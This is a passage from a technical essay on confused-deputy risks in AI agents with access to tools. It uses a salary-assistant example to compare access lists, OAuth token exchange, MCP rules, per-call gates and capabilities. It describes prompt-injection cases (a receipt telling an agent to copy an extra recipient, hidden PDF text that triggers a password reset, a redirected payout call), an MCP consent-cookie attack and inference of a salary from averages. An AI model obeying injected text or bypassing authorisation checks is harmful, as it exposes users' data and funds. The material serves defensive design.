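That upper limit does not control who ends up with the authority. In the Take-Grant model, which the UC Davis lecture also describes, subjects can pass on only rights they have and can take rights from others only if they hold a "take" right. Even so, any right held by one member of a connected group of subjects can reach every other member. Access to Lee's nine records could likewise spread through a chain of agents to half the company, even if no agent passed on access to any other record. Preventing that requires limits on who may delegate and to whom.

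### Lee's nine records and Dana's one

When the assistant works for a user, two limits apply. It cannot use access that it lacks, and it should not use access that the user lacks. The permissions that count for one action after the system has combined the two are the effective permissions. If $A$ is the set of records the assistant can read and $U$ is the set the user may read, the effective permissions are

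$$E = A \cap U.$$

All nine of Lee's records are among the assistant's 400, so when Lee asks for all salaries, the intersection contains nine records. When Dana sends the same message, it contains one, although the assistant's access is the same.

The calculation depends on which records each party can open, not just how many. If the operator limited the assistant to 50 records, and only four of Lee's nine were among them, Lee could open only those four through the assistant. Lee could still open the other five directly.

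Suppose Dana adds that Lee has approved her request. Without other evidence, her message shows only that she typed those words, so she still gets only one record. Lee would have to approve the request through a channel that reliably identifies Lee. Even then, Lee could share at most nine records, and only if company policy lets managers share what they may read. Dana would then get at most ten, including her own.

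Dana's claim is no better supported after the assistant repeats it. The assistant might forward her sentence to a second agent in the personnel department, which trusts the assistant as a company system. If the second agent assumes the assistant has verified the approval, it will treat Dana's unverified statement as official even though no one has consulted Lee.

Wei and Xiong prevent this by separating two channels. The authority channel carries grants and delegation credentials, with digital signatures that a checkpoint verifies. The data channel carries users' claims, documents, tool results and messages from other agents, none of which can add to a grant, whatever their wording. In their example, an assistant is authorized to send an expense summary to Alice and reads a receipt containing the words "also copy finance-bob". The model may follow this instruction and propose an email to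 Bob, but the checkpoint blocks it because the grant names only Alice.

Data can still influence a choice that the grant leaves open. If the grant had allowed either Alice or Bob as a recipient, the receipt could have caused the summary to be sent to Bob. Similarly, Dana's words can determine which year of her own salary history the assistant opens, but they cannot give it access to Lee's record. Blocking an email to Bob requires a grant precise enough to distinguish the recipients and a mail service that can report a message's recipient before sending it.

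### Services that must do what their users cannot

Some useful programs seem to break the rule. UC Davis slides show that everyone can read the Unix password file but only its owner can write to it. On traditional Unix systems, changing a password means changing a line in that file, so a user runs a program that has the owner's permissions. If the operating system limited the program to permissions that both it and the user have, only the administrator could set a new password.

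The compiler's usage log, STAT, is a similar case, because customers were not supposed to have write access to it. If the compiler had used only the customer's authority, it could not have kept the log.

In both cases, the user delegates no authority that she lacks. The administrator authorised the password program to change the file, and Tymshare authorised the compiler to write to STAT. Each chain of delegation starts with the service's owner, who held the authority and passed on part of it. The user supplies a request and some information, and the service acts under its owner's policy. Denning's wording is consistent with this, because the customer never passed STAT to the compiler as a parameter. Roman law made a similar distinction. Longchamps de Bérier quotes the jurist Julian, who wrote that only someone who held jurisdiction in their own right, rather than by another's favour, could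 delegate it.

This argument could justify too much. The salary assistant's operator did give it access to 400 records, and could describe showing them all to Dana as a service the assistant performs on its own authority. The password program is legitimate because its owner has limited it. Its fixed purpose is to replace a password. It checks conditions before acting, such as whether the user knows the current password. The user has little influence over what it does, because she chooses the new password but not which file it goes into or whose entry it replaces. An assistant that will read any record a user names has none of these limits.

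Canadian courts have drawn a similar distinction for officials. Keyes describes a by-law that had a city clerk issue permits for service stations to open at night, in rotation from a list. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted this in 1953 because the council had set out the procedure in enough detail, but it struck out a provision that let the clerk drop a station from the list on whatever evidence the clerk found satisfactory. Six years later, the court struck down a by-law that required the police director's approval for liquor licences, and one judge objected that no standard, rule or condition guided the director's decision. The password program resembles the clerk working through the list, while a language model with access to every record and an instruction to help staff with pay questions is closer to the police director.

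The company's average salary shows why user influence matters. If the company is happy for anyone to know it, Dana can properly use a tool that returns only that number. But suppose the tool also lets her choose which employees to include. She asks for the average $a$ of all 400 salaries, and then for the average $b$ of the 399 that remain without Lee's. Lee's salary is

$$400a - 399b.$$

Each answer is an average, but together the answers disclose a record that Dana is not allowed to see. A tool that takes no list of employees and always returns the company-wide average prevents this particular attack. If the company publishes new averages as people join and leave, Dana may still be able to work out individual salaries from the changes, so the owner has to consider the whole series of answers.

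Account recovery is a harder case than password changes or averages because the requester has to name the account but cannot log in to show that it is hers. If the service were using her authority, Denning's wording would forbid it to act on an account she cannot yet open. The service is therefore using the company's authority, and whether it does so legitimately depends almost entirely on the conditions it checks, such as whether the requester controls the registered mailbox. When that check failed at Meta, the service let strangers use the company's power over other people's accounts.

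### Permissions phrased in words

A program can easily compare two lists of record numbers. It can also compare places in a hierarchy, because a document inside a folder is inside everything that contains the folder. But people tend to instruct agents in sentences, and a program has no general way to decide whether one sentence permits less than another.

Ibrahim and Li give the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. If a proposal's third page is a budget, it is unclear whether the agent may correct a figure there. They conclude that attenuation needs an ordering of scopes by meaning, and that such orderings differ between fields. Their system leaves the ordering to whoever writes the policy. They consider it more practical to limit the resources an agent may reach than to list everything it may do.

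When a task is loosely worded, the access it requires can grow as agents delegate it, even though each step looks smaller. Suppose Lee asks the assistant to review the pay of the nine people Lee manages. The assistant asks a second agent to check whether that pay is fair, and the second agent asks a third to collect salaries for comparable jobs. Each instruction describes a smaller job and sounds like part of the one before. But comparable jobs exist throughout the company, so the third agent now has a reason to read the records of people Lee doesn't manage. The induction fails because a step can be part of the same job and still need further permissions. A language model asked to approve each step might well accept all of them.

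Limits can also disappear when one system translates them for another. Wei and Xiong trace an instruction to send a particular summary to Alice. One system turns it into a credential that allows the agent to send mail, and a later one checks only that the credential is valid. Each system verifies something, but by the end none enforces the restriction to that summary or to Alice. The theorem therefore needs credentials that carry the actual limits, not just a label such as "mail". Their model refuses any action whose effects a checkpoint cannot determine, which is safe but will also block some legitimate work.

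For the salary review, the system could turn Lee's sentence into a list of nine record numbers and show Lee the list before the first agent starts work. The agents could then describe their tasks to each other in any wording, while the database checked every request against the list. A mistake in the translation could still leave out a record Lee needs or include one of Lee's nine that is irrelevant to the review, but it could not add a record from outside the nine as long as the system also removed any record Lee lacks permission to access.

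### Requests that need two people's authority

Suppose Lee is allowed to read nine salaries and asks the assistant to copy them into a budget spreadsheet that Lee isn't allowed to edit. Dana is allowed to edit the spreadsheet because she maintains it, but the only salary she is allowed to read is her own, so neither of them can authorise the whole task.

If the system intersects Lee's permissions with Dana's, the task fails, because Dana cannot read the salaries and Lee cannot write to the spreadsheet. If it pools their permissions, the task succeeds, but the assistant could then also show Dana the salaries or let Lee rewrite the budget. The system should match each action with the person who can authorise it, so the assistant reads the salaries with Lee's permission and writes to the spreadsheet with Dana's. Tymshare's compiler gained the same ability to "switch hats" between the customer's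 authority and its own.

Copying the nine salaries into the spreadsheet also discloses them to Dana, who can open it afterwards. Lee's permission to read the records may not include permission to disclose them. Wei and Xiong treat reading and disclosing as separate effects, and a disclosure has named recipients. Under such a scheme, the assistant would need a grant to disclose these nine records to Dana, from someone entitled to give it. If Lee is not entitled to give that grant, the copy should fail, even though Lee may read every figure and Dana may edit every cell.

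Ibrahim and Li define group delegation as delegation that is valid only if several principals authorise it, for example two out of three directors. This differs from Lee and Dana's case because the directors approve the same action, while Lee and Dana would each approve a different one. Ibrahim and Li's basic model cannot count approvals in general, so a trusted component has to check that enough people have agreed before the system records the delegation.

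Pooling can also happen by accident when one agent serves many people. In Ibrahim and Li's schema for folders, an agent may view a folder if it has an active session in the right context and a delegation from someone who may view the folder. If Lee and Dana have both delegated to the same assistant, it can pass this check for Lee's folder while answering Dana. Giving the assistant a separate identity for each user would prevent this, as would also checking whose request the assistant is carrying out.

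## Checking each action against the user's own permissions

The effective permissions for Dana's request cover one record, but a database that checks only the assistant's permissions will still return 400 records. The most direct fix is to keep the access control lists but change whose entries the system checks. Every program that handles Dana's request must then keep her identity attached to it until the system decides whether to allow the request.

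### Older versions in Java and Android

While a program runs, it keeps a call stack, which lists the procedures that have started but not finished. Java and Microsoft's .NET used this list for a defence called stack inspection. Before a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, the system checks that every caller on the stack has the required permission. An untrusted procedure therefore can't gain permissions by calling a trusted one. If the customer had been below the compiler on the stack, such a system would have refused to open BILL.

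It would also have refused to open STAT, which customers had no permission to write to. Java dealt with this by letting trusted code mark an operation as privileged, which exempted the operation from its callers' limits. The mark worked much like Hardy's "switch hats" call, and its effectiveness depended on the programmer's judgement about where to put it.

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) describes two further weaknesses of stack inspection. Every language runtime has to implement it separately, and the requester must still be on the stack when the sensitive operation happens. Android apps call each other by sending messages, and each message starts a new stack, so the app that requested an action may no longer be on the stack when the action happens.

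Each Android app has its own permissions, for example to use the camera or send text messages. An app that lacks a permission can try to get the same result by sending a message to an app that has it. Felt and colleagues examined the 16 apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and 100 popular paid ones to see how many could be used this way. They found that 320 of the 872 apps, or 37%, held significant permissions and had a background component that any other app could call.

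That figure counts exposed apps, and an exposed app may still be safe. When the researchers looked for real faults in the preinstalled apps, they built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five apps. In one attack, an app without permission to control GPS sent the Settings app the same message that the buttons in Settings send, and Settings switched GPS on or off.

Felt and colleagues did not want a defence that relied on app developers, because a developer whose app gives away access suffers no harm from it. Of 50 randomly chosen apps with public components, only one checked its callers' permissions to protect a background component. They therefore put their defence, IPC Inspection, into the operating system. When a requester $R$ sends a message to a deputy $D$ at time $t$, the system reduces the deputy's permissions to those that both hold:

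$$P_t(D) = P_{t-1}(D) \cap P_{t-1}(R).$$

This stopped every attack they had built. The system normally starts a new copy of the deputy for each request, so that one requester with few permissions does not limit the app for everyone else. The copy that the user is working with keeps its permissions. Replies do not reduce any app's permissions, because otherwise an app with many permissions would lose some whenever it accepted an answer from an app with fewer.

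This protection would have required some legitimate apps to request extra permissions. Beer Cloud, which found bars serving a particular beer, used another app to scan barcodes and so had no camera permission of its own. Under the new rule it would have needed one, though it would never have used the camera directly. Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user for temporary approval in such cases, but did not implement this. An office with an AI agent faces the same pressure to grant extra permissions, because that is the quickest way to end complaints from employees the agent turns away for lacking them.

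### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

An agent and the database it queries usually run on different computers, so no single operating system can track who called whom. The request has to carry that information. Many online services rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf by presenting an access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, internet standard RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits a different service.

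The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user, from delegation, in which it identifies both the user and the program. With impersonation, the service that receives the token cannot tell the program from the user.

Suppose Lee logs in and asks the assistant for salaries. The runtime sends three things to the authorisation server, which issues tokens: Lee's token, the assistant's own token and the address of the salary database. The server validates both tokens and, if its policy allows, returns a new one with fields like these:

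```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://salaries.company.example",
  "exp": 1796465700,
  "sub": "lee",
  "scope": "salary.read",
  "act": { "sub": "salary-assistant" }
}
```

The `sub` field names the subject, Lee, and `act` names the actor, the assistant. `iss` names the issuer, and `aud` names the audience, the service meant to accept the token. `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds from the start of 1970. One sample token in the standard lasts one minute. `scope` lists the kinds of access the token allows.

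A token for Dana's request would differ in the `sub` field, which would name Dana. The database can check the permissions of both Dana and the assistant, find that only one record is open to both, and return it. Its log will then record who asked and which program acted, which isn't possible with a shared service account. The runtime can also keep the token out of the model's context, so that nothing Dana types changes the name in it.

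The token supplies the names for this comparison, but the database must still make it. The scope `salary.read` does not specify which nine records Lee may read. If the database checks only the `act` field, it will release all 400 records that the assistant can access. Jones and colleagues leave such matters to each deployment, including whether the server issues a token with two names. They also define an optional field, `may_act`, which names a party that may act for the user, so a server can reject an agent that Lee never authorised. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications give no consistent way to use `act` across different kinds of token or to record what type of entity the actor is.

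Even a correct token does not show that Lee wanted the action. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, Nik Kale describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset, all with valid credentials. Kale suggests that the software around the model compute a fingerprint of the user's request and the declared operation, sign it and send it with each tool call. A tool can then refuse an operation that does not match the fingerprint.

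This approach requires the software to work out the permitted operation without the model's help, which is easy for "summarise this PDF" but much harder for "sort out this customer's account". It would not stop Dana from getting all the salaries, because that is exactly the operation Dana requested.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol builds its authorisation on OAuth, and its security guidance covers a narrower confused deputy case than Dana's. An MCP server can connect many client programs to an outside service while identifying itself to that service with one fixed client ID. When a user first approves the connection, the service may set a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again.

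An attacker can exploit that cookie by registering a new client with the MCP server and sending the user a link. When she clicks it, the outside service detects the cookie and skips the consent page. An authorisation code then goes to an address the attacker chose. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use the outside service as that user. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires such a server to obtain each user's consent for each client before it forwards the request.

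Checking the user's permissions would not have protected her, because the attacker acts under her identity and has all her access. The attacker misuses the consent she once gave to the MCP server.

*Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, requires a server to reject any token not issued for it and forbids it from passing a client's token on to another service. To call another service, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server. Forwarded tokens would let clients bypass the server's limits on use, and the other service's logs could show the wrong origin for a request.

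The ban doesn't settle whose identity the separate token should carry. The blog post *MCP's identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (2025) found that the official MCP servers of Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each loaded one fixed credential at startup. The post calls this a rational response, arguing that the guidance forbids forwarding the user's token and that no standard carries the user's identity to the services behind the server. This somewhat overstates the gap, because token exchange covers this situation, but it helps only where the authorisation server and the service behind the MCP server both support it.

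The July 2026 rules contain a general instruction for servers to keep data from unauthorised parties, but they do not require the separate token to name the user. A salary server could therefore satisfy every specific rule about tokens and still be a confused deputy if it validated Dana's token, rejected everyone else's, and then queried the database through a service account that can read all 400 records.

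### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

If a database cannot handle tokens with two names, the operator can put a per-call check between the model and the tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) reports that common software for building agents does not include one by default. The paper audits the public code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. It examines whether fixed code compares the values in a proposed call with a policy before the call runs.

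LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools the model can use. LangChain then looks up the tool by name, commonly checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit also restricts calls to a list of permitted actions and to what its access key allows, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add stricter checks to these products, so the finding concerns their defaults. The audit did not cover any checks Stripe may run on its own servers.

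Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", where a capability is just an available tool, not the unforgeable reference Hardy meant. Gating controls whether the assistant can read salaries at all, but each call needs its own authorisation check to determine whether the assistant may read a particular record for a particular user. Checking the format of the arguments can't determine this, because Dana's and Lee's record numbers are equally well formed.

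The paper's remedy is a program called ScopeGate, which receives each proposed call and works through these steps:

1. If the operator's policy does not list the tool, refuse.
2. If a restricted argument, such as the account to pay, has a value outside its approved list, refuse.
3. If the call moves money, refuse unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy demands protection against repeated execution, refuse unless trusted software has supplied an idempotency key, an identifier that marks repeats of the same action.
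5. Allow the call only if it has passed every step, and treat any error as a refusal.

The decision does not involve a language model, and no part of the policy may come from a model's output. Otherwise an injected instruction could change both the proposed account and the list of approved accounts.

To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code executed the call against a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate blocked the same call at step 2. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 calls in a fixed set of bypass attempts, which used tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and arguments of the wrong type. The set had earlier exposed a flaw in a prototype. The value NaN ("not a number") got past the ceiling because the code checked only whether the amount was too large, and that comparison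 is always false for NaN.

In a further test, the language model GLM-5.2 had 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Of the rest, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These are small numbers, and one researcher wrote the program, the policy and the bypass set. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent random trials, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%. The better reason to trust the design is that it makes an exact comparison with a fixed list, so an attacker has no judgement to influence. The remaining risks are programming errors, like the one in the prototype, and tools that the operator forgot to put behind the check.

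ScopeGate as published might not stop Dana. Its approved lists are set per tool, and its algorithm uses the surrounding context only to find the idempotency key. If the salary tool's list contains all 400 record numbers because the payroll needs them, Dana's call passes every step. To prevent this, the operator would have to load a different list for each session, with one number for Dana and nine for Lee, and keep those lists consistent with the database. If the database can look up the user itself, the check is safer there.

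Checking each call separately also misses what a user can learn by combining results, as with the two averages that reveal Lee's salary. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified runtime enforcement and limits on aggregation as the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

### Narrowing access to the task

Lee may read nine salaries, but a request about one salary needs access only to that one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to allow only the tool calls a task requires. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, a list of rules about tools and their arguments. Fixed code then checks every call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

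In their running example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the chat service Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then compares the policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the old policy allows and $A(P')$ the set that the new one allows, Progent applies the update automatically when

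$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other update needs approval. If a recent message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, the model may propose a rule allowing it, but the solver will flag the rule as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. The attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, and the agent still completed about as many of its tasks. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. The approver in this test accepted every expansion, so the 1.0% figure is not evidence that approval helps. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that such reviews need not take a person much time. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from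 2024.

These were all injection attacks, and Shi and colleagues assume that the user's own request is benign. If Dana asks for all salaries, a policy written to fit her request will allow the assistant to read them. An operator can still stop her by adding a fixed Progent policy that overrides the one for the task, but someone has to put Dana's permissions into that policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the related objection that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. It adds that Progent does nothing about attacks on the text that an agent writes, a limit that Shi and colleagues acknowledge themselves.

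In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object to hand-written policies, which take security expertise to write, and to defences that rely on a language model, which lack rigorous guarantees. Their system starts from OAuth scopes, the named kinds of access a service offers. Some scopes include others. For example, full access to a mailbox includes permission to read it. MiniScope selects scopes using this ordering and then an integer program, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices.

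*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the lowest-weight combination of scopes is unique. Suppose one scope covers Lee's nine salaries and the employees' bonuses, and another covers the same salaries and the employees' home addresses. Either is enough for a pay review, and neither contains the other, so the choice depends on the weights somebody assigned to bonuses and addresses.

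Progent's rules apply to arguments, so they can separate one record from another. A scope such as `salary.read` usually doesn't distinguish between records, so even the smallest suitable set of scopes may give access to all nine of Lee's records for a question about one. MiniScope's advantage is that it needs no language model to decide what is allowed.

### Scheduled jobs

Lee might ask the assistant to send a pay report every Friday at 6 a.m., when Lee is not logged in. OAuth handles this with refresh tokens, which are longer-lived credentials that a program can exchange for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue a refresh token when the user will be absent. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, reports that the July version of the Model Context Protocol explains how clients can request refresh tokens. Tabata expects agents to need them more often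 because their work can continue long after the user has left.

Suppose Lee then moves to another department. If the database looks up Lee's current permissions each Friday, the report will leave out whatever Lee can no longer see. If it relies on the permissions recorded in an older token, the old access may continue. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange does not tightly link the new token to the original, so cancelling the original does not automatically cancel the new one. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising individual calls from maintaining least privilege over an authorisation's whole lifetime. The Friday report could pass its check every week while the assistant held access it didn't need on the other six days.

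The nightly payroll has no requesting user, so the assistant properly runs it with its own permissions. This becomes dangerous when users can add jobs to the schedule. If Dana asks for a list of all salaries every night, and the scheduler stores her request without her name, the job will run with the assistant's access to 400 records. Felt and colleagues saw the same weakness in their Android defence, since an app could save a request and perform it after regaining its full permissions. They expected this to be rare, but saving requests for later is an ordinary feature of AI agents. The scheduler therefore has to save the requester's identity too, and check that person's permissions when the job runs.

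### Channels with several users

If Dana and Lee talk to the assistant in a shared channel, the system needs a rule for whose permissions to check. If it checks those of whoever sent the latest message, Lee can ask for nine salaries and pass the check, and the assistant will post them where Dana can read them. The database applied Lee's permissions correctly, but it received no information about who else could read the channel.

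The system could instead allow the assistant only the permissions that everyone present shares. No record is open to both Dana and Lee, so the assistant could not read any. Felt and colleagues found the same problem with apps that can exist in only one copy, such as a music player. Each less privileged requester further reduces the app's permissions, and the app does not regain them until it closes. Their remedy, a separate copy for each requester, also suits agents as long as each copy has its own context and replies privately. The assistant could then send Lee the nine salaries in a direct message, but it would no longer take much part in the channel.

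### Users with too much access

A check against the user's permissions is only as strict as those permissions. If Lee once worked in personnel and nobody removed the old access, the assistant can read all 400 records for Lee without breaking any rule. Lee may never have noticed the leftover access, but a model that searches every available source will find it. The developer in the Supabase demonstration was also authorized to access the data the attacker wanted.

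The check can also make this worse over time, for the same reason that Beer Cloud would have needed a camera permission. If the system requires the employee's own permissions for every action, an employee who wants the company's average salary through the assistant needs access to 400 records. Granting that access would be far riskier than giving the assistant a separate tool that returns only the average.

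### Data left over from earlier sessions

After the payroll run, the assistant might keep a summary of the salaries in its memory. If Dana asks about them the next morning, the model can answer from the summary without proposing a tool call, so a per-call check has nothing to examine. The Android defence by Felt and colleagues excludes the equivalent case, in which an app obtains the phone's location for its own purposes and later gives the stored value to an app that lacks the permission.

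Search indexes raise the same problem on a larger scale. An index is a prepared copy of many documents that a program can search quickly, and an operator often builds it with an account that can read everything. When Dana searches, the assistant reads the index instead of the original records, so the records' access control lists are not checked. The operator has to store the permissions alongside each piece of text, filter the results for each user, and update the stored permissions when the originals change.

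The Model Context Protocol's guidance has a similar rule for data that a server keeps between requests. The server gives the client a handle for the data, such as a shopping cart number. Under the guidance, the server should file the data under both the handle and the user's verified identity, and refuse anyone else who presents the handle. This works when the data belongs to one user, but a summary of 400 salaries has no single owner and may draw on records with many different lists of permitted readers.

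### Two arguments that need different authority

Suppose the company gives the assistant a tool that takes a salary record and an audit log as arguments, reads the record, and adds a line to the log. Lee may read the record but must not be able to write to the log, because Lee could then cover up an improper search. If the system checks both arguments against Lee's permissions, the log entry fails. If it checks both against the assistant's permissions, Dana can name any record and the tool will read it. If it accepts either the user's or the assistant's authority for each argument, it has the same flaw as Tymshare's operating system.

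The tool's programmer can solve this case by using Lee's token for the record and the assistant's own credential for the log. Fixing the log's name in the code is safer still, because the model then cannot supply another. The programmer of a general file-copying tool cannot assign credentials this way in advance, because the destination is sometimes a file that the user chose and sometimes one that the operator told the assistant to maintain. The tool receives only a file name, which does not show whose authority should apply.

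## How capabilities stop a deputy from using the wrong authority

Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem was to give a program capabilities instead of file names. Each capability includes its own permission, so the program doesn't have to work out whose authority applies.

### The compiler case with capabilities

In Hardy's design, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer gives it a capability for the debugging output file. The compiler writes statistics through Tymshare's capability and debugging output through the customer's. It needs no file names, and the operating system doesn't look up anyone's permissions when the compiler writes, because the capability itself grants permission.

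Customers still type file names, so some program has to turn a name into a capability. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, does this with Unix file descriptors. A file descriptor is a reference to a file that is already open, and it determines whether the holder may read or write. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the customer's permissions, the attack on BILL fails as follows:

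1. The customer names BILL as the destination for debugging output.
2. The launcher asks the operating system to open BILL for writing, with the customer's permissions.
3. The operating system refuses, so the launcher has no descriptor to pass on.

At Tymshare, the compiler received the text "BILL" and used its own licence to open the file. In a capability system, the compiler accepts only a file that is already open, and the customer cannot get an open file for BILL, so the customer has no way to make the harmful request. The same restriction protects STAT, which a narrower licence would have left exposed.

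The compiler's programmers could still make a mistake, such as sending debugging output through the STAT capability, but they could find it by reading their own code. Unlike Tymshare's licence, an extra capability would not have changed which files the existing debugging code could write to.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage. But he reports that his capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several mechanisms for naming and security. He was not a neutral judge, since he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, which developed the capability-based operating system KeyKOS.

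### What separates capabilities from access control lists

Miller and colleagues found that people used the word "capability" for different things. Some thought of a capability as a key, which the holder can copy for anyone and must match to the right door. Most working capability systems instead use object references. A program can address a resource only through such a reference, which also gives it permission to use the resource. The table compares both models with access control lists on the seven properties that Miller and colleagues define.

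| Property | Question | Access control lists | Keys | Object references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designation without authority | Does designating a resource always convey the authority to use it? | No | No | Yes |
| Dynamic subject creation | Can a running program create new holders of authority? | Not in practice | Yes | Yes |
| Subject-aggregated authority management | Do holders manage their own authority, instead of owners editing a list for each resource? | Not in practice | Yes | Yes |
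| No ambient authority | Must a program select the authority it uses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Composability of authorities | Can a resource hold authority over other resources? | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| Access-controlled delegation channels | Must a program have access to another before passing authority to it? | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| Dynamic resource creation | Can the system control access to resources that appear while it runs? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

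The property "no designation without authority" rules out the attack on BILL. Access control lists cannot have this property, because anyone can name a file, and the permission to use it is stored separately. A system with this property also has no ambient authority, because every request must designate a resource, and if the designation carries the authority, the requester selects that authority by making the request.

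A deputy with no ambient authority can still use the wrong authority. Suppose the compiler holds a capability to BILL for billing and receives another from the customer for debugging output. It is safe if it always uses the customer's capability for the customer's file. But if it tries every capability until one works, it will overwrite BILL just as it did at Tymshare. The "switch hats" call had the same weakness, since it helped only where programmers selected the right authority.

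Dynamic subject creation can keep users' authority separate in an assistant that serves many people. Systems with access control lists usually assign permissions to accounts, so everything running under one account has the same access. In a capability system, each running copy of a program can hold its own references, so the copy that serves Dana need not hold any of Lee's.

### Three objections to capabilities

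Many people learn access control from a permission table like the one for Dana, Lee and the assistant, in which each column is an access control list and each row lists one principal's capabilities. The table shows permissions at a single moment, but not the rules for changing them or how programs refer to resources. The two approaches differ in both respects, so Miller and colleagues call the belief that they are equivalent the equivalence myth. An entry in a capability list points to a resource and can serve as its name. An entry in an access control list points to a principal, so programs need separate names for resources. The compiler received BILL as one of those names.

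Capabilities that are object references can confine authority, despite the objection that a holder can give a copy to anyone. A program can pass such a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. If no chain of references leads out of a group of programs, no member can pass anything out.

W. E. Boebert made an influential argument to the contrary in 1984. He imagined a system with two security levels, in which a high-level program may read a low-level file but must not write secrets into it. A low-level program that has a capability to write to the file stores that capability in it. The high-level program reads the capability and can then use it to write secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues accept that this works if a capability is just a string of bits that any file can contain. But most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission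 to read a file's data does not let a program take capabilities out of it.

The third objection is true: nobody can take a capability back from its holder. But the giver can arrange in advance to make it useless. Suppose Lee wants to let a colleague's program read a record for a week. Lee's program creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch, and gives the colleague's program the forwarder instead of the capability for the record. The forwarder passes each request through the switch to the record. When Lee turns off the switch, it drops its reference to the record, so the forwarder can no longer reach the record. Anyone the colleague passed the forwarder to loses access too. David Redell described this method in 1974.

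Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) adds that such a forwarder can limit the number of uses, expire on a set date or log who received it and why. The essay concedes that plain capabilities provide no way to know who has access. It argues that access control lists only appear to provide this information, because people share passwords. An assistant who knows the boss's password has all the boss's access, and the logs show only the boss's name. The point about lists is fair, but an auditor of salary records would still want a forwarder that keeps a log.

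### The salary assistant built from references

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) explains how the seL4 operating system kernel makes capabilities unforgeable. The kernel keeps them in memory that no program can reach, and a program refers to a capability by its address in the program's own list. Machine-checked proofs establish that a component can read or change only what its capabilities allow. The proofs apply to particular configurations, assume that the hardware works correctly, and do not cover leaks through timing.

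The salary assistant's runtime can treat the model in the same way, by keeping the references to itself and giving the model short handles for them. When Lee uses the assistant, the system works as follows:

1. Lee logs in. A grant service, made of fixed code, checks the access control lists and creates a read-only reference to each of the nine records Lee may read.
2. The runtime stores the references in a table for Lee's session and shows the model the handles `record_1` to `record_9`, with the employees' names.
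3. The model proposes reading `record_4`.
4. The runtime looks up `record_4` in Lee's table and uses the reference stored there. If the table has no such entry, it refuses the call.
5. The tool's code adds a line to the audit log through the assistant's own reference to the log, for which the model has no handle.

Dana's table has one entry, so if she asks for all salaries, the model can propose reading only her own record. The lookup fails if she types `record_4`, and no tool accepts Lee's employee number if she types that instead. The nightly payroll runs as a separate process with its own 400 references, and the runtime puts none of them in Dana's table.

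A general file-copying tool also works under this design. The model supplies one handle for the source and another for the destination, and each points to a reference with its own permission. The same call can therefore include a user's file and the operator's file without the tool having to distinguish between them.

The grant service still makes an ordinary permission check, and it needs access to all 400 records. If it gives Dana nine references by mistake, no later step will correct the error. The advantage is that one piece of fixed code makes the decision before the model produces any output. However, the references, like old access tokens, keep working after Lee changes departments unless the grant service issued them through forwarders and someone turns those off.

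### Keeping secret tokens away from the model

On the internet, a capability is often a secret token, a long string that gives access to whoever presents it. Boebert's attack works where capabilities are strings, and a model can copy text from its context into an email or a web form. The runtime should therefore never show the model a token.

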